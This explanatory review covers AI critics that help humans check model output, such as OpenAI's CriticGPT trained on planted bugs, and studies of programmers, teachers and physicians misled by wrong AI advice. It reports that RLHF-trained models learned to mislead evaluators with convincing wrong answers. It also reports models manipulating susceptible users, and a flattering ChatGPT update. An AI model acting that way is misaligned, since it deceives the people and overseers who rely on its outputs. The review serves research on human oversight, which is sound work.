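Next, she tried the bug on an existing critic model. The critic reviewed the code three times, and she was meant to submit the bug only if at least one critique missed it. Otherwise, she had to think of a trickier one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, and even bugs that the critic usually finds can pass it. If a critic finds a bug with probability q on each attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic finds 80% of the time therefore passes in about half of cases, and one that it finds 50% of the time passes in 88%. This leniency is useful because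 contractors can learn little from ranking critiques that all missed the bug. OpenAI also replaced the critic twice during data collection, so that later bugs had to get past a better model.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and the fourth her own description of the bug. On seven-point scales, she rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions but sometimes preferred a model's critique.

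OpenAI fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used RLHF to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The token counts that McAleese and colleagues published imply a fairly small data set of about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unaltered ones. Even so, by a rough extrapolation, a model without this RLHF training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

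### Why a known bug makes the ranking more reliable

One request was for a function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's code correctly created a new list each time. The contractor changed it to create one list and repeat it n times. If a user asks for three lists, both versions display three empty lists, so the altered code seems to work. But in the altered version, all three are the same list, so if the user adds a 5 to the first, it also appears in the other two.

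Suppose one critique complains that the function's name is not very descriptive, and another warns that the lists are shared. A reviewer who doesn't know how Python repeats a list might prefer the first, which is easy to confirm, and suspect that the second is wrong. The contractor who planted the bug can't make this mistake, because she only has to check whether each critique matches her own description of the bug. Saunders and colleagues had used recorded flaws to measure how well reviewers did, and OpenAI now also used them to train the critic.

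When no bug is known in advance, contractors may favour the better-written critique, fail to recognise an obscure claim as true, or overlook a problem that every critique omits. Consistent with this concern, contractors agreed more often about whether a critique included the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. On ordinary low-rated code with no bug description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs also did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect noisier rankings were the cause, but GPT-4 rather than people judged the critiques in that comparison.

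The contractor can easily check whether a critique identifies the known bug. But if the critique about shared lists also claims that the function will run out of memory, she has to work out for herself whether this is true. The training data were therefore probably more useful for training the critic to find bugs than for training it not to invent them.

### Choosing how many claims to make

Each CriticGPT critique consists of highlighted passages of code with a comment on each. After RLHF, the model made few claims, and most of them were accurate. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore added a search that runs whenever the model writes a critique.

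The search forces the model to keep quoting. A program inserts the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a passage and comment on it. The program collects four such continuations and keeps the two with the highest reward scores. It then opens another quotation at the end of each and collects four continuations from both, which makes eight. After two more rounds of eight, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques to choose from. The program selects the one with the highest total of

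reward score + w × number of highlighted passages

where w is a weight that the developer sets. An invented example shows what the weight does. Suppose a program has two real bugs and the search produces these three critiques:

| Critique | Passages | Content | Reward score | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | one real bug | 2.0 | **2.1** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
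| B | 3 | both real bugs, one nitpick | 1.5 | 1.8 | **2.4** | 3.0 |
| C | 5 | both real bugs, one nitpick, two hallucinated problems | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | **3.1** |

The program chooses A with a weight of 0.1, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5. Moving from A to B raises recall from 50% to 100% and leaves precision at 100%, because a nitpick is still a true claim. Moving from B to C leaves recall unchanged and lowers precision to 60%. The formula gives the same bonus for a hallucinated problem as for a real bug. Only the reward score can discourage false claims, so the quality of the search is limited by how well the reward model recognises them.

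OpenAI tried four weights, which produced critiques that averaged two, three, four and five passages, and normally used the weight that produced four. When the researchers applied the same search and reward model to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but did not reach the same precision.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which weight is best for RLHF, because testing each one would have required a separate set of human judgments and a separately trained model, which was too expensive. They also measured their published trade-off on answers with a known bug. A developer whose model usually writes sound code needs to know how often the critic objects to sound code, and should probably choose a lower weight, because false alarms matter more when flaws are rare.

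### What reviewers achieved with CriticGPT

The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time. In the assisted condition, the form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and the reviewer could delete, edit or add comments. Reviewers often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but they seldom added their own. Other contractors, who could see a description of the known bug, then rated the finished critiques without knowing where they came from.

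Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than unassisted reviewers did, and contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think reviewers working alone caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. They rank some reviewers' unfamiliarity with the Python library in question second and the difficulty of the bugs third. If they are right, the critic's lead came partly from making more comments rather than from greater insight.

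Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than unassisted reviewers, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They made false or trivial claims more often than unassisted reviewers and less often than CriticGPT. Their main contribution was to remove bad comments, which was useful because CriticGPT alone did not match their combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy at any setting of the search.

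The study's best-known figure, 63%, is used for two different comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred critiques by models to critiques by people in 63% of cases, while OpenAI's summary gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. Both are correct. In the paper's detailed results for natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT to unassisted reviewers 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT 62.7% of the time.

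Contractors preferred the critiques of assisted reviewers to those of unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. The 95% interval here runs from about 56% to 65%, and 50% would mean no difference, so the preference is probably real but modest. OpenAI's summary says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure measures which critique another contractor preferred, not how often either reviewer reached the right verdict on the code.

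OpenAI tested whether critiques helped contractors identify correct code in a smaller experiment, described in the paper's appendix. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT's solutions to programming contest problems, with one solution in each pair that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy.

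The conditions were unfavourable to the critic. The researchers had to generate many solutions to get pairs that people found hard to tell apart, but gave an early critic, without the search, only one attempt at each. When a critic objects to both solutions, the reviewer must also work out which objection is false. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger critics. But RLHF usually collects choices between two answers, and critiques did not clearly improve those choices here, although they had improved written reviews in the main experiment.

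In a more encouraging experiment from the same appendix, OpenAI trained models to estimate whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, without saying where. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Asking for a specific flaw therefore often exposed an error that the overall estimate had missed, whereas in the summary experiment the model had been better at detecting a flaw than at stating it.

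### How far the results apply

CriticGPT reviewed short programs. The answers with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), and 95% had 660 or fewer. Each was a single block of code, whereas software agents now change many files at once. A bug may also arise because two files, each correct, rely on different assumptions, leaving no single line for a critic to highlight. McAleese and colleagues did not study such cases.

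The differences between planted and natural bugs affected the critic as well as the test. Before OpenAI added the search, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rarely planted. A critic can thus score better on the measure its developer tracks while becoming less likely to mention problems that contractors seldom think to plant. The search reduced this weakness.

It is also unclear how much a more specialised reviewer would benefit. McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could outperform their models, and they chose contractors who were typical of ChatGPT's annotators, not the best available. An engineer who knows the relevant library would find more bugs alone, leaving the critic less to add, but she would also be better at recognising problems it had hallucinated. The experiment compares reviewers with and without help, but not reviewers with different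 levels of expertise, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

McAleese and colleagues assume that if contractors catch more bugs, developers will get better training data and the resulting model will write better code. The largest gap in the evidence is that they did not compare a model trained on assisted judgments with one trained on unassisted judgments. The labels could even get worse if reviewers often accept the same false claim in the critiques.

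### Whether better critiques train a better model

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption in an experiment on video captions. A model drafted detailed captions for short videos. An expert with experience in film, game capture or motion design wrote a critique explaining what was wrong and how to fix it, and the model used the critique to revise its caption. The researchers then trained another model on the drafts, critiques and revised captions.

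To test how much critique quality mattered, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage the critiques in controlled ways. For example, if a caption says that a man is wearing white, and the expert's critique says that he is wearing black, the inaccurate version says that he is wearing blue. The incomplete version doesn't mention the clothing, and the unhelpful version says only that he isn't wearing white. The researchers trained a model on each version and scored its captions by their overlap with reference captions, measured by BLEU-4. They also tested how often each model could tell a revised caption from the flawed draft, where guessing is right half the time.

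| Critiques in the training data | Caption score | Chose the revised caption |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after a second expert's check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques before this check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Unhelpful | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

The models trained on damaged critiques were all much worse. Cen and colleagues also trained a model on the revised captions alone, without critiques or labels showing which caption was better, and it scored 12.0. Inaccurate critiques therefore removed nearly all the benefit of the additional training data.

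The comparison cannot show whether false claims do more harm than omissions, because the researchers replaced true points with false ones, which left many of the inaccurate critiques incomplete as well. If false claims were more harmful, that would be a reason to choose a low weight in CriticGPT's search.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to expert annotation because nobody damaged these critiques on purpose. Only the top 3% of more than 600 applicants qualified for the work, and they trained for a month. Even so, having another expert check and correct their critiques raised the caption score from 14.8 to 18.2. The check also covered the captions and came with bonuses for annotators and reviewers, so more careful critiques may not explain the whole gain.

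The reference captions came from the same process as the best training data, and BLEU-4 rewards similar wording, so the scores may exaggerate the differences. In this experiment, people wrote the critiques and the model learned from them directly, whereas CriticGPT writes critiques that affect training only through a person's judgment. The experiment is good evidence that errors in critiques can reach the trained model, but it doesn't show that AI assistance improves the data.

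Research on mathematics gives some idea of how much error in critiques training can tolerate. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compared critiques that address the actual problem with a generic placeholder. Relevant critiques raised scores by 1.5 percentage points on one set of problems, and by 5.0 and 4.4 points on two sets of contest problems. Irrelevant critiques did worse than the placeholder on one of the contest sets. The 4.4-point gain is fragile because it comes from a 2024 contest with only 30 problems, so it represents little more than one problem.

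*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) inspected 50 critiques that GPT-4o had written for training data and found inaccuracies in about 20%. Training a model on such critiques was still more effective than training it to imitate correct answers. Moderately noisy critiques can therefore be useful, but neither study involved human reviewers who might have been misled by them.

### Later experiments with programmers

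Professional developers did not find more of the issues planted in whole programs when they had help from ChatGPT. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in programs of 75 to 528 lines, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to bugs in the logic.

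Each developer reviewed different programs under different conditions. In one, the developer had no AI review. In another, the developer started from a review that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, had written in response to a simple prompt. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that identified every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told developers that it was AI-generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
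|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review provided | none | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the developer's final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

If developers alone find half of the issues, ChatGPT finds 42%, and their findings are independent, developers who keep all of ChatGPT's valid points should find about 71%. Developers given ChatGPT's review found 50%. Perhaps ChatGPT mostly identified issues that they would have noticed anyway, but the last row of the table suggests that they also searched less widely. On one program, three developers without help raised eight issues at places in the code that no other reviewer in their group had mentioned, while three developers with ChatGPT's review raised three.

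The experiment is small, however. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval runs from about half to double the odds. For an issue that developers find 50% of the time, that means a rate between 33% and 66%. Tufano and colleagues therefore cannot rule out a considerable benefit or considerable harm, although even 66% is below the 71% expected under independence.

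ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues, but most of the extra issues were minor. Two other developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that developers found on their own averaged 1.8, and those that ChatGPT added averaged 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, including the use of base 8 instead of base 16 in a program that converted numbers to hexadecimal. AI reviews did not save time, even when they were complete, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

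In both this experiment and OpenAI's, the assisted reviewers ended up close to the level of the critic, which may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. CriticGPT was much better at finding planted bugs than the contractors, so its critiques helped them. ChatGPT's reviews contained fewer of the planted issues than developers found alone, so developers had less to gain from them. The tasks also differed, since most of the issues in the later experiment concerned how easy the code was to maintain. If assisted reviewers do end up close to the critic's level, a better critic should help more, but developers will tend to miss whatever it misses.

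So that reviewers still search the code for themselves, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing them the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. Developers may prefer to see the AI review first because it is convenient, even though this may narrow their search most. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried one tool that provided an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

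Additional AI output can also slow reviewers down. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomised trial of a tool that writes code changes in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when the tool showed more of these changes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Meta then hid them from reviewers by default, showing them only to the code's author, and the delay disappeared. The tool proposed fixes rather than critiques, but reviewers have a similar responsibility to check critiques.

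### How well programmers check what a model tells them

The benefit of any critique depends on whether a programmer can tell a true statement about code from a false one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that reports an error if a condition is false. Each programmer saw ten short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's result was correct.

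One assertion in the paper tests a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The assertion compares pairs of numbers but skips those with equal values, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself. If 1.0 appears twice and no other numbers in the list are that close, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion wrongly reports an error. The mistake is easy to miss because the condition looks like a sensible precaution.

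The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In follow-up sessions, ten developers described their thinking as they worked. They often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description, which can make a faulty assertion seem correct if its parts resemble the description.

Explanations of the assertions, also written by models, didn't improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations reduced accuracy compared with exact ones, with an odds ratio of 0.58. That would lower the accuracy of someone who would otherwise be right 62% of the time to about 49%. Programmers who saw poor explanations were also more confident than those who saw none (4.25 compared with 3.99).

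The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this matters less than usual because Kaufman and colleagues controlled their accuracy. It matters more that the explanations described what an assertion does, whereas a critique is a claim that something is wrong and can include an example that proves it. For the faulty assertion, an exact explanation would be that it ignores equal values. A good critique would be that it fails when 1.0 appears twice, which the programmer could confirm by running it. The results are a reason to be wary of fluent commentary on code, but they don't show that specific critiques would fail.

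In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change to a program and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect. If these results also hold for critiques, telling reviewers that a comment comes from a model may not make them more careful, and they will be more likely to accept false comments on complex code, where they most need help.

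### What newer critics still miss

Tests of newer critics working without human reviewers give some idea of how much these critics could help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced code and analyses and planted errors in them, and models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini reviewed the work. Even the combined findings of separate reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. This share is not comparable with CriticGPT's results because a model, rather than people, planted the errors and a program decided which findings matched.

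Running a critic several times can raise recall. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment on 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Combining several AI reviews of each request raised F1, a score that balances precision and recall, by up to 43.67%. In the paper's own tests, each additional reading added less, but the tests found no point at which the gains stopped. The paper reports the false-alarm rate beside every recall figure, because each reading can add false claims for a person to check.

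AI critics and human reviewers may complement each other if they notice different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments on 179 pull requests with those of the original human reviewers. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had suggested, but it also raised many other points, about 40% of which were meaningful. This small overlap is promising for assisted review, provided that reviewers still look for problems themselves and can quickly dismiss the additional points that aren't meaningful.

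Very small experiments suggest that expert annotators' own search for errors matters most when finding a bug requires specialist knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as ignoring the special leap-year rule for the turn of a century, Claude found all five in every run. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known rates. In all five runs, Claude criticised the function for assuming that the data were sorted, but declared it correct. A specialist could recognise the wrong method, but the critique would direct her attention to the sorting.

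## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

Claude's complaint about the sorting could have misled a specialist, but no specialist read it. Most experiments with critiques also don't test whether wrong advice misleads people, because the advice in them is largely right. When Tufano and colleagues gave developers a review that identified every planted issue, the developers usually reported all of them. A developer who checked each comment would have scored the same as one who copied the whole list, and their scores would have differed only if some of the advice had been wrong.

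Researchers can measure this difference by planting errors in the advice. They decide which recommendations will be false, assign experts or cases at random to true advice, false advice or none, and compare the verdicts. Let N be the experts' accuracy without advice, R their accuracy with right advice and W their accuracy with wrong advice. If a share c of the advice is right, their average accuracy with it is cR + (1 − c)W, which is higher than N only if

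c > (N − W) / (R − W)

If experts are right 70% of the time without advice (N), 90% with right advice (R) and 40% with wrong advice (W), more than 60% of the advice must be right for it to improve their accuracy overall. If experts are more credulous and W is 20%, the threshold rises to 71%. The formula assumes that the AI's mistakes fall on cases of average difficulty, which is reasonable for errors planted at random, but natural errors tend to fall on hard cases. An experiment also needs a group without advice to estimate N. Several of the best-known experiments lack one, so they show how much worse experts do with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

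### Misleading answers and misleading critiques

A model can mislead an annotator with a flawed answer that looks sound or with a false critique. A good critique can expose a flawed answer, such as the function that accepts "/safedir_old". An annotator who believes a false critique marks down a sound answer or, if the critique is false praise, approves a flawed one.

The best-known result on misleading answers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with an ordinary RLHF process and gave people about three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Some evaluators judged answers to questions about long texts, and others, who could program, judged solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted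 rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

This early result comes from small models and hurried evaluators who had no critiques. Specialists with an hour and a good critic might do much better. Later evidence supports the mechanism but does not involve experts. In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible while behaving normally with the rest. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and attributed the flattery partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

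The same pressure could act on a critic trained with RLHF, such as CriticGPT, because a persuasive false comment could in principle earn a high score. But Wen and colleagues studied only answers, so their experiment does not show whether RLHF also makes false critiques more convincing.

### False scores for teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study in education, is the closest test of misleading critiques. Twelve people with teaching experience rated twelve videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the first round, they worked alone. In the second, they saw an AI judge's score and explanation for each criterion, recorded how far they agreed with the judge, and could change their own rating.

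The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. They excluded cases that had no clear consensus or required knowledge from outside the video, which left 26 planted errors. They counted an error as caught if the expert rated her agreement with the AI as 1 or 2 out of 5.

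By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of the reference. They caught 55% of the four-point errors, the largest the scale allows, but only 29% of the two-point errors. They caught false praise (51%) somewhat more often than false criticism (40%), but with only nine errors of one kind and 17 of the other, this difference could be due to chance.

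About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, and roughly 59% of the experts' objections were justified. If only one score in 20 had been wrong, about 19% of the same experts' objections would have been justified. A developer could therefore use objections to decide which critiques to check again, but should not discard a critique just because one expert objects to it.

An expert can fail to object to a false score without adopting it. The experts changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Only about one in six of the changes after a planted error, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the false score and away from the correct one, so the false scores did little direct damage. But the experts also left most of their ratings unchanged when the AI was right, which limited how much it could help them.

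Experts changed their ratings on only about 15 of the 80 scores that the AI got right, and the published rates imply that about nine in ten experts did so on each of these. Either a few explanations persuaded nearly everyone or the experts did not decide independently. In both cases, the experiment's 1,272 individual ratings provide less information than their number suggests.

Another weakness is that a single researcher set the reference scores after seeing the experts' first ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The experts' average error on unaltered items, measured against these scores, fell by 0.14 points (from 0.87 to 0.73) after they saw the AI's advice. The improvement is between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference is calculated only from the experts' first ratings. No group rated the videos twice without AI, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practice could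 explain some of the gain.

The detection results depend less on the reference. A randomly chosen planted error had a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen sound score about 77% of the time, whichever reference the researchers used. However, the experts' initial agreement with one another was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38). An expert who has already given a video 2 points has a reason to reject an AI score of 5 even if her own score is wrong.

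One unplanned case suggests that detection would be much worse when experts lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI flagged this, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the AI's objection had been false, these experts would have had little basis for rejecting it. The 44% figure does not cover such cases because the researchers excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge.

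### Physicians who receive wrong diagnoses

In most medical experiments, the AI proposes a diagnosis instead of criticising someone else's, and the physician then gives her own. This task differs from annotation, but it involves a similar decision about whether to trust a plausible claim.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

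Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the partly flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

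The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the partly flawed recommendations were worse than none. It also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the harm, but does not show that training is useless.

In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI advice, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. At these rates, a hospital would lose the entire benefit if about one in five predictions came from the biased model.

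Correct advice often helps less than expected because physicians reject some of it. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The interval for the difference runs from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible. Physicians can thus be too sceptical of good advice as well as too trusting of bad advice, so making them more sceptical in general would not solve the problem.

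#### When the expert would have made the same mistake

Natural errors complicate the measurement because a physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have copied it or reached it herself because the case was misleading. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated these possibilities by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some.

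Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they saw the suggestion and in 38.8% if it was hidden. About two thirds of the apparent copying would therefore have happened anyway. Seeing the suggestion may account for the remaining 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19).

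Overall, the physicians did better with the assistant. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison group could not look anything up, which probably increased the difference, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant. The hidden-suggestion design is still valuable for annotation, because a developer could use it to find out whether a critic's false comments change experts' verdicts or merely coincide with them.

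#### When the AI misses something

AI advice can also mislead by leaving something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which breast-screening specialists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the specialists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images for less time.

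Only ten specialists took part, and the 60 examinations included an unusually large number of AI errors. But the result is direct evidence that people search less carefully when they have help. This is relevant to any critic that comments on minor problems and misses the serious one. A reader may assume the rest of the work is sound because the critic didn't comment on it, even though the critic made no false claim that the reader could have checked.

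Physicians may not correct the AI even when contrary evidence accumulates. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI classification that wrongly identified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well for all patients, but most physicians gave more doses to the supposedly sensitive ones and judged it more effective for them. The physicians' attitudes towards AI and views of its reliability made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, and the physicians failed to notice.

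### Whether experience protects experts

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested whether experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, although the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

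| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct category, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

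The size of the effect is uncertain. The study did not include readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Also, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a much higher rate than in systems hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many experiments, found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians perform better, but not specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of the benefit.

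Developers who hire annotators face a dilemma, because the people whom a critic helps most are often the least able to reject its false claims. Hiring a senior specialist offers some protection, but the mammography results suggest that it is far from complete. Seniority in a broad field may offer no protection on a question outside the specialist's own area.

### Changing the order and display of advice

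If training and seniority only partly protect experts from wrong advice, developers can change what experts see and when they see it. Some of these remedies have been popular suggestions for years but haven't been tested directly, and the existing tests use different tasks and different kinds of wrong advice.

#### Judging first

The experts in EduPanel recorded their own ratings before they saw the AI's, and they rarely adopted a false score. No group saw the AI's scores first, so the experiment cannot show that the order was responsible. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several interface designs with lay participants. People relied less on wrong advice when the interface made them think for themselves, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's, but they liked these interfaces least.

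Having experts judge before they see the AI's advice may also reduce the benefit of correct advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on diagnostic software, which found that suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. EduPanel's experts were similarly reluctant to change their ratings when the AI was right. However, the first verdict is useful to a developer because comparing it with the final verdict, on items with a known answer, shows how many correct judgments the advice reversed and how many errors it fixed.

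Checking the AI's work also takes time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which twelve computer scientists and psychologists, all with grading experience, supervised an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's grade. They soon found this inefficient, and many became frustrated or bored. One participant said she still had to read and assess everything, and then compare her grades with the AI's as well.

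After discussing their experience, the participants preferred to check only some of the tests, such as those with full marks, no marks or a borderline result. Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each grade from their proposed interfaces because it encouraged people to regrade everything. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the AI's errors the participants found, so the workshops show what experts want from such a system but not whether their preferred methods would catch more errors.

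#### Displaying confidence

Many workshop participants wanted to know the AI's confidence level for each grade so that they could start with the least certain ones. Dratsch likewise told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a version of this idea in a randomised trial with deliberately wrong advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about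 half the loss from flawed advice in the 2025 trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models.

The traffic light showed the average rating from three models made by different companies, rather than the confidence of the model that gave the advice. The trial's registry entry lists GPT-5.1, a Claude model and a Gemini model. Using these ratings probably made the planted errors easy to detect, since the researchers had changed the recommendation to one that a good model would not normally give. A natural error that all three models shared would get a green light, so the signal needs a test with natural errors before developers can rely on it. The trial tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure only in combination, so it cannot show which of them helped.

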